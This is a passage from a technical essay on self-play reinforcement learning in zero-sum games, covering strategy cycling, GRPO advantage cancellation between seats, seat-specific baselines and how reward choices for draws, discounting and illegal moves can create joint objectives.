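g is not the gradient of any function. If it were, that function would rise all the way around the loop, because a step along a gradient raises the function wherever the gradient isn't zero. But the network returns to its starting point, where the function must have its original value. The same argument rules out any other measure of progress that depends only on the network and rises at every step.

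Each update produces a version of the network that beats the one before. For example, with a step size of 0.1, the network moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.48, 0.36, 0.16), and the new version beats the old one by 0.028 points per game. But the network moves in a cycle, and two thirds of the way round, it loses to the version it started from.

Each step of this size also widens the circle by about 5.8%, because a straight step at right angles to the radius ends further from the centre. After twelve steps the circle no longer fits inside the triangle of possible probabilities, so the program has to push the network back whenever a probability would become negative. Prajapat and colleagues found that ordinary gradient training performs poorly and even diverges in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*,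 also report that play against the latest version orbits the equilibrium in both games.

The average over a full circle, however, is exactly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the one strategy that no opponent can beat. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for a family of games that extends rock-paper-scissors to any number of moves. Both players start from the same strategy and use the same algorithm, as they do in self-play with shared parameters. In the limit of tiny steps their play conserves an energy, and with finite steps the energy never falls. Even so, for almost every starting point and a large enough fixed step size, the average of all strategies so far approaches an equilibrium, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. A program that kept its old versions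 and picked one at random for each game could therefore play well, even though its latest version keeps cycling.

Adding a skill term to the game stops the cycling. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) does this with a penalty Ω on strategies. The penalty subtracts Ω(x) from seat 1's payoff and adds Ω(y), so the game stays zero-sum and −Ω acts as a skill function. The paper uses it to prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the balanced strategy adds an inward pull to g. With small steps, the circle becomes a spiral that ends at the centre.

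### Larger games contain both

Rock-paper-scissors and High/Low are pure cases. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The transitive part of the result between networks v and w is f(v) − f(w), where f(v) is v's average result against a chosen population of networks. The cyclic part is the remainder, in which each network's wins and losses against the population average out to zero. Because the skill function f depends on the chosen population, it measures skill against those particular opponents.

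Their experiments include Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and whoever has more coins in most areas wins. Cycles are easy to find among the possible splits. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). Judged only by its final network, self-play did worse in this game than three methods that train against a population of opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues counted all the networks it had produced along the way, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three, which fits the result about averages in rock-paper-scissors.

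Board games have cycles too, although they look more transitive. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the one before it, with the first beating the last. The proof uses strategies that nobody would play. They send each other messages through their early moves on half the board, then win or lose on purpose depending on which strategy they face. Each can send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough to identify one strategy among 2^1000. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to be most common among middling players and to shrink among the strongest, which gives the spinning top shape of the title, and they found this shape in the nine games they examined.

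Such cycles can occur in real self-play runs. *JiangJun* (2023) reports them among successive AlphaZero agents that learned xiangqi (Chinese chess) by self-play. Cebra and Strang cite research on Go programs that can defeat superhuman systems but lose to amateurs.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can hide cycling. Cebra and Strang show that similar players can nearly always be ranked so that each beats all those below it, as long as the self-play gradient isn't zero where they are. Halving the spread of a group of players reduces the expected squared size of the transitive part of their results to about a quarter, and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less. A training run in which every version beats the one before may therefore be improving overall, as in High/Low, or cycling. Matches between versions from far apart in the run are a better test.

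The lack of a joint objective doesn't determine which of these is happening. The update can still carry a learning signal, as it does in both High/Low and rock-paper-scissors. In transitive games, that signal is the gradient of a fixed objective, the network's skill against other players.

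## How the cancellation appears in sampled updates

The results so far concern averages over every game the network could play. A training program has only a batch of finished games, so its estimates of those averages are noisy.

Suppose a programmer wants the two seats to cooperate and credits every action of both seats with the summed return R1 + R2. Write s1 for the log-probability gradient of seat 1's actions in one game and s2 for that of seat 2's actions. Since R1 + R2 is always c, the game contributes

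c(s1 + s2)

to the update. Both s1 and s2 average to zero, so the average update is zero, as the proof requires, but the contribution of a single game usually isn't.

In High/Low at θ = 0, the log-probability gradient is 1/2 for High and −1/2 for Low, and c = 1. The table gives one game's contribution to this update and to the own-return update, with and without a baseline.

| Picks (seat 1, seat 2) | Probability | Summed return | Summed return minus c | Own return | Own return minus 1/2 |
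|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| High, Low | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low, High | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low, Low | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Variance | | 1/2 | 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

The summed-return update takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Averaged over 128 games, it still has a standard deviation of 1/16, so θ wanders at random. The training logs would show nonzero gradients and changing parameters, although the network isn't learning anything. Subtracting c from the summed return makes every contribution zero. With a baseline of 1/2, the own-return update averages 1/4 over the same batch with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so its signal is easy to tell from the noise.

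The own-return samples contain some of the same noise. One can split a game's contribution into two parts:

R1s1 + R2s2 = (c/2)(s1 + s2) + ½(R1 − R2)(s1 − s2).

The first part is half the summed-return sample, and its expected value is zero. The second is the sampled version of the competitive part. In High/Low, the first part contributes 1/8 to the total variance of 3/16, and a baseline of c/2 removes it. Games that score a win as 1 and a loss as −1 have c = 0, so they don't have this noise.

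Real runs can also contain updates with no signal. In the GameSmith runs with the CRAB baseline, every game ended with the same return in between 4% and 13% of the groups of repeated games. Li and colleagues point out that if every available action would have led to that return, the group's average gradient is zero, and a baseline that differs from the return only adds noise. None of the weights in those runs was exactly zero, so such games would still have moved the parameters.

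### One text with two opposite scores

Many language-model systems set the weights with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) gives the usual recipe:

1. The program samples a group of responses to the same prompt, or a group of plays of the same game.
2. It scores each one and computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores.
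3. It subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. It weights the log-probability gradient of each response by its advantage, and it limits how far one batch can change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word).

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method is attractive because the group mean replaces a second network, which would need considerable computation to estimate the returns. The recipe also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

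GRPO is the method behind the cancellation that Nie and colleagues found when each response scores r as the row player and −r as the column player. The proof of their Theorem 2 takes a group of G responses:

1. The group has 2G scores, r1 to rG and −r1 to −rG. Their mean is exactly zero.
2. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the average squared r. If σ is zero, every score is zero and so is the update.
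3. Otherwise, response k has an advantage of rk/σ as the row player and −rk/σ as the column player.
4. Both advantages multiply the log-probability gradient of the same text, so the two products add up to zero.

In a game with c = 1, the scores are r and 1 − r, and the group mean is 1/2. Subtracting it leaves r − 1/2 and 1/2 − r, which cancel in the same way. Subtracting the group mean therefore removes the noise that a summed-return update would otherwise have.

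Nie and colleagues exclude self-play with separate copies of the policy, and also designs that normalise the two roles' scores in asymmetric groups. Splitting the scores into a row group and a column group wouldn't by itself prevent the cancellation. The column mean would be the negative of the row mean and the standard deviations would be equal, so each text would still get two opposite advantages.

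The limit on token probabilities doesn't restore a signal either. If other terms in the update have already made a token much more likely, the limit removes the positive advantage and leaves the negative one, which pushes the probability back down. If the token has become much less likely, the limit leaves only the positive advantage, which pushes the probability back up. In both cases, the remaining advantage pushes towards the old policy, regardless of which strategy was better.

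In ordinary self-play the two seats produce different texts, so putting their scores in one group doesn't cause this problem. In High/Low, half the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the advantages are 1 and −1, and the average update at θ = 0 is 1/2. This is twice the own-return update, because normalization divides by the standard deviation, which is 1/2.

### A baseline for each seat

A group that contains both seats has a mean return of c/2, which is a poor baseline if one seat usually wins. Consider a version of High/Low in which seat 1 wins every tie and the network has a seat label and a separate parameter for each seat, both set to zero. Seat 1's expected return is 3/4 and seat 2's is 1/4. With a baseline of 1/2 for both seats, each seat's contribution to the update has a variance of 3/64. With baselines of 3/4 and 1/4, the variance falls to 2/64 and the mean contribution stays at 1/8.

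The improvement depends on the seat label. If one parameter controls both seats, the baselines of 3/4 and 1/4 raise the variance of the combined update from 2/32 to 3/32. The expected return is a good baseline for each seat's contribution taken alone, but the noise in the two contributions can partly cancel when they are added, and the baselines affect how much of it cancels.

SPIRAL uses seat-specific baselines under the name role-conditioned advantage estimation. After each game, the program updates the running average b for that game and seat and then computes the advantage A:

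b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b.

This b includes 5% of the current return, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the actions it helps to score. Substituting the first formula into the second gives A = 0.95(R − old b), so this only shrinks the average update by 5% and doesn't change its direction.

In a zero-sum game, these baselines also preserve the cancellation. Both averages start at zero and R2 = −R1, so seat 2's baseline is always the negative of seat 1's. The two advantages therefore add up to zero in every game, and crediting both seats with that sum would produce no update.

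*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) applies the same idea to a model that writes questions in one role and answers them in the other. The baseline for an answer is the average score for its question, and the baseline for a question is the average over all the questions in the batch.

GameSmith needs a different estimate because a run visits most of its hundreds of game variants only a few times. The CRAB baseline combines two predictions of a seat's return. One is the seat's average return in the other games of the same variant in the current batch. The other comes from a linear model, fitted on earlier batches, that uses the variant's rules, its size and the seat as inputs. In the main runs, the program plays each sampled variant five times and gives the two predictions equal weight. Suppose the seat won three of the other four games and lost one, for an average of 0.5, and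 the linear model predicts 0.1. The baseline is then 0.3, so a win gets 0.7 and a loss gets −1.3. The program also subtracts half of an estimated value of the current position.

None of these quantities depends on the action being scored, so CRAB does not change the average update. Li and colleagues tested it by freezing a checkpoint and playing 1,500 games. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch average alone, 0.129 for the linear model alone and 0.096 for the mixture. No such baseline can remove the variance of the returns themselves, which was 0.92, so by Li and colleagues' formula the mixture cuts the noise by only about an eighth compared with the batch average.

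The constant sum also limits what the linear model can learn. A rule that helps the first mover hurts the second mover by the same amount, but the model adds the same number for the rule whichever seat it is predicting. If the program fits the model on both seats' returns, these effects average out, and the model mostly learns how much moving first helps across all games.

### A baseline that creates a joint objective

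A baseline that depends on the outcome can change what the network learns. *Breaking the Impasse* uses one on purpose. In its language games, self-play often settled into a state where nearly every match ended the same way. The baseline then came to equal the return, so the advantages went to zero and learning stopped. This is unrelated to the cancellation between seats, because each seat's advantage vanishes separately.

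The remedy raises the baseline for the most common outcome and lowers it for the others. The program mixes a slow running average with the highest value a faster running average has reached so far for the most common outcome, and with the lowest value for the others. These extremes get more weight as the outcomes become more uniform and the averages more stable.

Suppose seat 1's fast average has ranged from −0.2 to 0.6, so in a zero-sum game seat 2's has ranged from −0.6 to 0.2. Suppose also that the extremes have a weight of one half and that "common" describes the result of the whole game, such as a win for seat 1. After a common result, half of each seat's highest average is added to its baseline, which is 0.3 for seat 1 and 0.1 for seat 2. After a rare result, half of the lowest is added instead, which is −0.1 for seat 1 and −0.3 for seat 2. The returns and the slow averages cancel between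 the seats, so the two advantages add up to −0.4 after a common result and 0.4 after a rare one.

Both seats now gain from a rare result. The game is still zero-sum, but the numbers that multiply the log-probability gradients no longer sum to zero, and the update contains a common part that pushes both seats away from the usual outcome.

### SPIRAL without its baselines

Liu and colleagues tested role-conditioned advantage estimation by training a second model without it. The second model's reasoning text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began to answer with a bare action such as "bet". Its performance fell from 44% to 40% on general reasoning and from 35% to 12% on mathematics. The model trained with role-conditioned advantage estimation kept writing responses of about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and its general reasoning performance rose from 40% to 47%. They call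 the failure "thinking collapse" and variously say it happened within 100 steps, at around step 150 and after step 200.

Liu and colleagues blame variance for the collapse of the model trained without baselines. The size of that model's gradient spiked erratically and then fell almost to zero, whereas with the baselines it stayed near 0.1. They also write that the opposing goals of the two seats can make training unstable, but the goals were equally opposed in both runs. With or without the baselines, R1 + R2 was zero, S had zero gradient, and the average own-return gradient for any given network was the same apart from the factor of 0.95. The cancellation therefore can't explain why only one of the models collapsed.

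The gradients at the end of the failed run are tiny because a model that gives the same short answer nearly every time has log-probability gradients close to zero, so they aren't a sign of cancellation either. In High/Low, the update p(1 − p) likewise approaches zero as the network settles on one pick.

Noise with an average of zero can do more than slow training down. SPIRAL's program shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds 1 and limits how far a batch can change the probability of a token. Large random spikes trigger these limits more often, so noise can change the average step even if it doesn't change the average gradient. Nie and colleagues saw noise do similar damage in a setting with no opposing seats. When they cut the effective batch size to 2, the gradient spiked to as much as 93 times its usual size and training collapsed within 500 steps.

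Training without baselines but with much larger batches would test the variance explanation more directly. If variance is causing the collapse, the larger batches should delay or prevent it.

MARSHAL provides a partial comparison. Yuan and colleagues normally subtract a separate mean for each seat, and in one experiment they used a single mean for both. For zero-sum outcomes that mean is close to zero, so it is nearly the same as having no baseline. Scores are on a normalised scale, and "larger poker" is a variant that the poker model didn't train on:

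| Trained on | Tested on | Separate means (first, second mover) | Single mean (first, second mover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3, 32.1 | 82.7, 31.2 |
| Simple poker | Simple poker | 79.0, 22.5 | 75.4, 19.6 |
| Simple poker | Larger poker | 63.9, 62.1 | 35.7, 21.5 |

Using a single mean hurt performance in larger poker, but the models could still play their own games, and the tic-tac-toe model improved as first mover. So dropping seat-specific baselines doesn't always cause a collapse. MARSHAL starts from a model that can already reason and adds rewards for valid and concise answers, either of which may have prevented one. In a cooperative card game, where the two seats' returns are similar, the single mean lowered the score only from 55.6 to 52.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that separate means are critical only when the seats' returns differ.

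### Unequal weights for the two seats

The own-return update gives both seats the same weight. Suppose a program instead gives seat 1 a weight of w + d and seat 2 a weight of w − d. The update is

(w + d)∂1J1 + (w − d)∂2J2 = wg + d(∂1J1 − ∂2J2).

In a constant-sum game ∂2J2 = −∂2J1, so the last bracket is ∂1J1 + ∂2J1, the gradient of J1(θ, θ). The update becomes

wg + d∇J1(θ, θ).

The extra term is the gradient of a fixed function, seat 1's return in self-play. The network can raise this return by playing better in seat 1 or worse in seat 2.

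If the seats have separate parameters, a positive d smaller than w only makes seat 2 learn more slowly. With a shared parameter, the effect can be drastic. In matching pennies, a network without a seat label has g = 0 at every θ. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let p be the probability of heads. Seat 1 wins when the coins match, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If d is positive, however small, the update is

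2d(2p − 1)p(1 − p),

which pushes p away from 1/2. A network that starts at p = 0.6 wins 52% of its games in seat 1. It ends up showing heads almost every time, so seat 1 wins almost every game and seat 2 does exactly what makes it lose. In the original High/Low game, by contrast, J1(θ, θ) is constant and unequal weights have no effect.

Dividing each seat's advantages by their own standard deviation keeps the seats' weights equal in a constant-sum game if both sets of returns come from the same games, because R2 = c − R1 has the same standard deviation as R1. The weights differ only if the program uses different games for the two seats, or adds rewards that vary more in one seat than in the other. SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith don't divide by the standard deviation. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), a self-play system for checking image captions, doesn't either, because rescaling becomes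 unstable when the scores in a group are nearly equal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) normalises the advantages of its attacker and defender roles separately. If that includes rescaling, the roles' weights would stay equal only if their rewards had the same spread.

Length normalisation is a more likely cause. MARSHAL's objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens and each seat's total by its number of turns. If seat 1 writes 1,000 tokens per turn and seat 2 writes 500, seat 1's tokens get half the weight of seat 2's, which makes d negative and a third the size of w. The number of turns has a similar effect. In a full game of tic-tac-toe, the first mover has five turns and the second has four, so their turns count for 1/5 and 1/4 each. These weights vary from game to game and can depend on the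 network's own choices, so the formula with a fixed d is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues avoid dividing by length in SPIRAL because it can cause bias.

Programs can also filter games by outcome. Training only on the winner's moves doesn't in itself favour either seat. It gives the winner's moves a weight of 1 and the loser's a weight of 0, which is the own-return update without a baseline, provided the games come from the current network. But the update favours seat 2 if seat 1 wins more often and the program averages each seat's winning games separately. If seat 1 wins three quarters of the games, this averaging multiplies seat 1's weight by 4/3 and seat 2's by 4, so d is negative and half the size of w. SPIRAL's self-play loop trains on every game, and Liu and colleagues used filtering only for a comparison model, which learned to imitate 25,000 winning trajectories from a larger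 model's self-play.

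## When the two returns do not add up to exactly the same number

The proof assumed that R1 + R2 equals c in every episode, but it only needs S(θ), the average of that sum over episodes, to be the same for every θ. The gradient of S(θ) is then zero even if the sum differs from one episode to the next.

For instance, the sum may depend on things the network can't influence. Suppose the program tosses a coin before each game of High/Low to decide whether the winner gets 1 or 10. The returns sum to 1 in half the games and 10 in the other half, so S = 5.5 however the network plays. Training on a mixture of games with different constants is harmless for the same reason. If the network could choose the stake, S would depend on θ, and both seats would do better by always playing for 10.

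The sum can even depend on the picks without creating a joint objective, provided the effects cancel on average. Suppose the total payout rises by 0.2 when seat 1 plays High and falls by 0.2 when seat 2 does. If p and q are the probabilities that seats 1 and 2 play High, the expected total is S = 1 + 0.2(p − q). A network without a seat label always has p = q, so S = 1. A network with a seat label could play High in seat 1 and Low in seat 2, raising S to 1.2. Whether there is a joint objective can therefore depend on the network as well as on the rewards.

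Small departures from a constant sum have small effects. As before, let s1 and s2 be the log-probability gradients of the two seats' actions in one game. The policy gradient formula gives

∇S = average of [ (R1 + R2 − c)(s1 + s2) ],

because subtracting c makes no difference on average. If the sum never differs from c by more than ε, the gradient of S is at most ε times the average length of s1 + s2. This bound is looser for language models, since every token of a long response adds to s1 + s2.

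### What a draw is worth

So far, a coin toss has settled ties in High/Low, which gives each seat 1/2 on average. Suppose a tie pays each seat 0.6 instead. The two returns now add up to 1.2 after a tie and to 1 otherwise. In self-play the picks match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

S = 1 + 0.2(p² + (1 − p)²).

The slope of S with respect to p is 0.8p − 0.4, which is 0.2 at p = 0.75. A network that plays High three quarters of the time can raise both seats' expected returns by playing High more often, because it will tie with itself more often.

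To see how much of this slope enters the own-return update, write out seat 1's expected return:

J1 = 0.6pq + p(1 − q) + 0.6(1 − p)(1 − q).

With q fixed, the slope of seat 1's return with respect to p is 0.4 + 0.2q, or 0.55 at q = 0.75. Seat 2's slope through its own play is also 0.55, so the update is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1, compared with 1 in the original game. The extra 0.1 is half the slope of S, because the own-return update always contains half the gradient of S. These are all slopes in p, and multiplying them by p(1 − p) = 3/16 converts them to slopes in θ.

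The same calculation works for any tie payment. At p = 0.75 it gives:

| Each seat's payment for a tie | Slope of S | Common part | Competitive part | Own-return update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

With a reward of 0.6 each for a tie, the network still learns to play High every time. Below p = 1/2, however, the common part pushes it toward Low, because playing Low more often makes ties more likely. If the network starts at p = 0.25, S falls from 1.125 to 1.1 and then rises to 1.2.

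If each seat receives v for a tie, the update is 2(1 − v) + 2(2v − 1)p. When v is between 0 and 1, so that a tie is no better than a win and no worse than a loss, the update is positive at every p between 0 and 1. Outside that range, training can end at a value of p other than 1. With v = 1.2, a network that starts below p = 1/7 learns to play Low, so every game is a tie. With v = −0.5, two Highs give both seats such a low return that the network settles at p = 0.75.

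Game libraries usually avoid the problem by scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0 for both seats. *Tic Tac Toe* in PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games, uses these values, as do Li and colleagues in GameSmith. When they trained models on the three SPIRAL games, the share of drawn games rose from 7–13% in the first 20 steps to 25–31% in the last 20. The returns add up to zero in a draw as in any other game, so the extra draws brought no joint gain and need not mean that the seats had learned to cooperate. Li and colleagues say the models learned to play these games to a draw, as two good players do at tic-tac-toe.

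If a draw had given each seat a reward of 0.1, the two seats could have gained jointly by drawing. S would have been 0.2 times the draw rate, rising from 0.014 to 0.05 in the run with Qwen3-4B-Base, where draws rose from 7.1% to 25.0%. The network might also have found easier ways to draw. The SPIRAL games run on *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng et al., 2025), a collection of more than 57 text games for language models. TextArena's guide for game authors, *Create a Game*, lists stalemate, running out of turns and mutual agreement as ways a game can end in a draw. A network that gains from draws could offer them in one seat and accept them in the other.

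A limit on the number of turns raises the same issue. If an unfinished game gives both seats 0, the total stays constant when a win is 1 and a loss is −1. But when a loss is 0, an unfinished game totals 0 and a finished one totals 1, so both seats benefit from finishing on time. Giving each seat 1/2 for an unfinished game would fix this by keeping the total at 1.

### Discounting and the length of the game

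Many programs discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a number slightly below 1 once for each move before it. With a discount of 0.99 per move, a reward after T moves is multiplied by 0.99^T.

Subtracting 1/2 from every chess score makes no difference on average, unless the program discounts. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give typical lengths of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. The table shows the summed return for these lengths and for a shorter game of 40 moves:

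| Length of game | Win 1, loss 0 | Win 0, loss −1 | Win 1, loss −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 moves | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 80 moves | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 150 moves | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |

With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, shorter games raise the expected return of both seats. If each seat wins half the time, its expected discounted return is about 0.33 in a 40-move game and 0.22 in an 80-move game. Both seats would therefore have a higher expected return if whichever one fell behind gave up quickly. If the reward is instead 0 for a win and negative for a loss, longer games raise both expected returns.

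Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 removes the joint objective, because discounting shrinks both scores by the same factor, so they still sum to zero. The winner still gains by finishing early, and the loser gains by holding out. Under the 1 and 0 scoring, the loser's return is 0 however long the game lasts, which gives it no reason to defend a lost position.

This difference can be hard to spot because changing the scores from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1 doesn't change who wins. GameSmith avoids the issue because each seat's return is the undiscounted outcome of the game.

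### Separate clocks

Even a zero-sum game can have a joint objective if the program discounts each seat's rewards using a separate count of time steps. This can happen when it stores the two seats' experience separately and counts only a seat's own moves as steps.

*MultiAgentEnv Delayed rewards*, a thread on the forum for the Ray software, explains that Ray's reinforcement learning library holds a player's rewards until that player next acts or the game ends, then writes the total into that player's own training data. In the thread's tic-tac-toe example, the winner gets 5 and the loser gets −5. Suppose the program then multiplies each player's reward by 0.99 for every move that player has made. If the first mover wins on its third move, its opponent has made only two, so the returns are 4.85 and −4.90, which add up to −0.05. If the second mover wins on its third move, both have made three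 moves, so the sum is slightly higher, at zero.

When the seats take turns strictly, their move counts never differ by more than one, so the effect is small. It grows when one seat acts more often, and TextArena lets game authors give a player several actions in a row. Suppose one seat makes 40 moves and the other 20, with a score of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the seat with 20 moves wins, the returns are 0.82 and −0.67, which sum to 0.15. If it loses, the sum is −0.15. A network with a seat label could raise S by letting the seat with fewer moves win.

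If a language model's reward were discounted per token, each seat's discount would depend on how much that seat writes. At 0.9999 per token, a winner that wrote 1,000 tokens would get 0.90 and a loser that wrote 5,000 would get −0.61, for a sum of about 0.30. The sum would be highest if the winner were brief and the loser wrote at length. Counting both seats' moves on one shared clock prevents this, and so does using no discount.

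### Illegal moves

Programmers also have to decide what happens when a network attempts an illegal move. PettingZoo includes a wrapper for this, which is a layer of code around a game. When a player makes an illegal move, the wrapper ends the game, sets every player's reward to 0, and gives the offender a penalty the programmer has chosen. The offender loses, according to the wrapper's description, but the opponent doesn't get the reward for a win. In the tic-tac-toe environment, the offender gets −1 and the opponent gets 0, so the returns add up to −1 instead of 0.

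A variant of High/Low shows how much this matters. Score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose seat 1 picks before seat 2, still in secret. With probability u, a pick is illegal (for example, "Medium") and ends the game. By symmetry, legal play is worth 0 to each seat on average. One rule gives the opponent of an offender 0, as PettingZoo does, and another gives the opponent 1. The slopes below are with respect to u, at u = 0.1, so negative numbers push towards legal play:

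| Opponent's reward after an illegal move | S | Common part | Competitive part | Own-return update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

PettingZoo's rule creates a joint objective, which supplies nearly half the update. But the network learns to play legally almost equally fast under either rule, since avoiding the penalty already raises each seat's own return.

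A shared interest in legal play is still a joint objective, but it is mostly harmless because each seat already has its own reason to play legally. It disappears once the network never makes an illegal move, because every game then sums to zero again. Until then, it can slightly affect the style of play, since both seats gain from simple positions or short games, where there are fewer chances to make an illegal move.

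The joint interest is clearest in lost positions. A seat that is sure to lose gets −1 whether it plays on legally or makes an illegal move, but the two returns add up to 0 after an ordinary loss and −1 after an illegal move, so only the summed return gives a reason to play legally. A smaller penalty for illegal moves could even make them attractive. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists rewards for a chess environment in which an illegal move gets −0.1 and a loss gets −1. The default opponent there is a chess engine, so this isn't self-play, but in a self-play version where illegal moves ended the game, a losing player could get 0.9 more by making one.

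TextArena leaves more of these choices to game authors. Its guide describes a function, set_invalid_move, whose consequences range from a warning to losing the game, but it doesn't specify the opponent's reward. An author who wants a constant sum can declare the opponent the winner. The guide does something similar in the word game Don't Say It, where mentioning the opponent's secret word makes the opponent the winner.

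However, awarding the opponent a win after an illegal move rewards players for provoking illegal moves, for instance by writing something confusing. Guertler and Cheng (2025) point out in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)* that in conversational games, a player's full action becomes part of what the next player reads. A developer may reasonably prefer a small joint objective to a game that a model can win by confusing its opponent.

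### Rewards for legal moves

Some programs reward valid moves as well as penalising invalid ones. Guertler and Cheng's training script adds 1 for each valid move and subtracts 1 for each invalid one, on top of the game outcome. A valid move therefore earns 2 more than an invalid one, which is as large as the gap between winning and losing in a game scored 1 and −1. The script attaches each bonus to the move that earned it and later normalises the rewards within each game type. If every move is valid, they all get the same bonus and the normalisation removes it.

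In their run, the rate of invalid moves fell steadily. Games of Colonel Blotto also became longer, because an invalid move ends that game. Guertler and Cheng use invalid moves and game length as their first signs that self-play is working, though they compare reading such curves to reading tea leaves. Unlike the average win rate in self-play, these measures can improve for both seats at once. But a falling rate of invalid moves doesn't show that the joint objective is responsible, because each seat's own interest is enough to cause it, as the High/Low variant shows. They measured playing strength against a fixed opponent, and the model's win rate more than doubled in most of the games.

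Bonuses have a different effect if the program credits a move with all the rewards that come after it, as many learning algorithms do. UnstableBaselines' *Train a reasoning model to play tic tac toe with PPO*, a tutorial for the same training software, suggests a bonus of 0.1 for a valid move and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid one. Across both seats, the bonuses total 0.5 in a game that ends after five legal moves and 0.9 in one that fills the board. If those bonuses count towards earlier moves, both seats gain from making the game last, which is easiest if neither tries to win early. The incentive remains even when all moves are legal. A penalty for illegal moves with no bonus for legal ones would avoid it.

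### Subtracting the other side's reward

One way to guarantee a constant sum is to subtract the opponent's reward from each side's own. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019.

A reward for winning alone would have been zero-sum, but games last about 45 minutes, and OpenAI (2018) also rewarded things like wealth and kills. Some of these can go up for both teams at once. The program therefore subtracted the other team's average reward, to stop the agents from "finding positive-sum situations". On GitHub, dfarhi, in *Dota Reward Function*, gives the formula, where i is a hero's number:

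hero_rewards[i] −= mean(enemy_rewards).

Suppose one hero earns 5 and its four teammates earn nothing, while each enemy earns 2. The team averages are 1 and 2. Subtracting the other team's average from each hero's reward leaves the first team with 3, −2, −2, −2 and −2, and each enemy with 1. The teams' totals are then −5 and 5, which sum to zero. This holds for any two teams of equal size, because each team loses exactly what the other earned. But the program has to compute both averages before it changes any rewards. If it updated the first team and then used that team's new average to update the second, each enemy would get 3, and the ten rewards would add up to 10.

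Without the subtraction, both teams could gain from a truce. Under the published weights, a hero gets 0.006 for each unit of gold. If the teams leave each other alone and every hero collects 100 gold, the ten heroes earn a total of 6 before the subtraction and 0 after it. Without the subtraction, buildings would give an even stronger reason for a truce. A first-tier tower at full health is worth 2.25 to each hero on the side that owns it. When it falls, the five defenders lose a total of 11.25, and the building score gives the attackers nothing. The subtraction gives each attacker 2.25, so destroying the tower is worth as much to the attackers as keeping it is to the defenders.

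With two seats, the subtraction replaces R1 with R1 − R2 and R2 with R2 − R1. The own-return update then becomes ∂1D − ∂2D, where D = J1 − J2 as before. This removes the common part and doubles the competitive part. In High/Low with ties worth 0.6, a win now earns a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the update rises from 1.1 to 2. Halving the differences would bring the update back to 1, as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the subtraction would remove the joint gain from cooperation, so it suits only developers who want pure competition.

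OpenAI Five also multiplied each reward by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so a reward at the 45-minute mark counted for about a tenth of its original value. OpenAI separately raised the per-step discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. Neither creates a joint objective, because the ten rewards add up to zero at every moment and both teams' rewards are scaled and discounted in the same way.

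Berner and colleagues kept the subtraction in the system that beat the champions. OpenAI's 2018 post and dfarhi's note explain why it was used, but neither describes a run in which the teams settled into a truce. They support the subtraction as a precaution but don't show how much difference it made.

### Fixed scoring code and tests

GameSmith faces a different problem because a language model writes its games. Li and colleagues base each game on one of three templates, and the model only fills in functions that decide, for example, which moves are legal or who has won. Fixed code, which the model doesn't write, then turns the result into rewards that sum to zero.

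In the negotiation template, two players trade resources that they value differently, so a good trade can benefit both. But the player whose holdings grow more in value wins. If one player's holdings grow by 5 and the other's by 3, the returns are 1 and −1, just as they would be for growth of 50 and 30. If each player's reward were instead the growth in the value of its own holdings, the players would have a joint objective of finding trades that benefit both.

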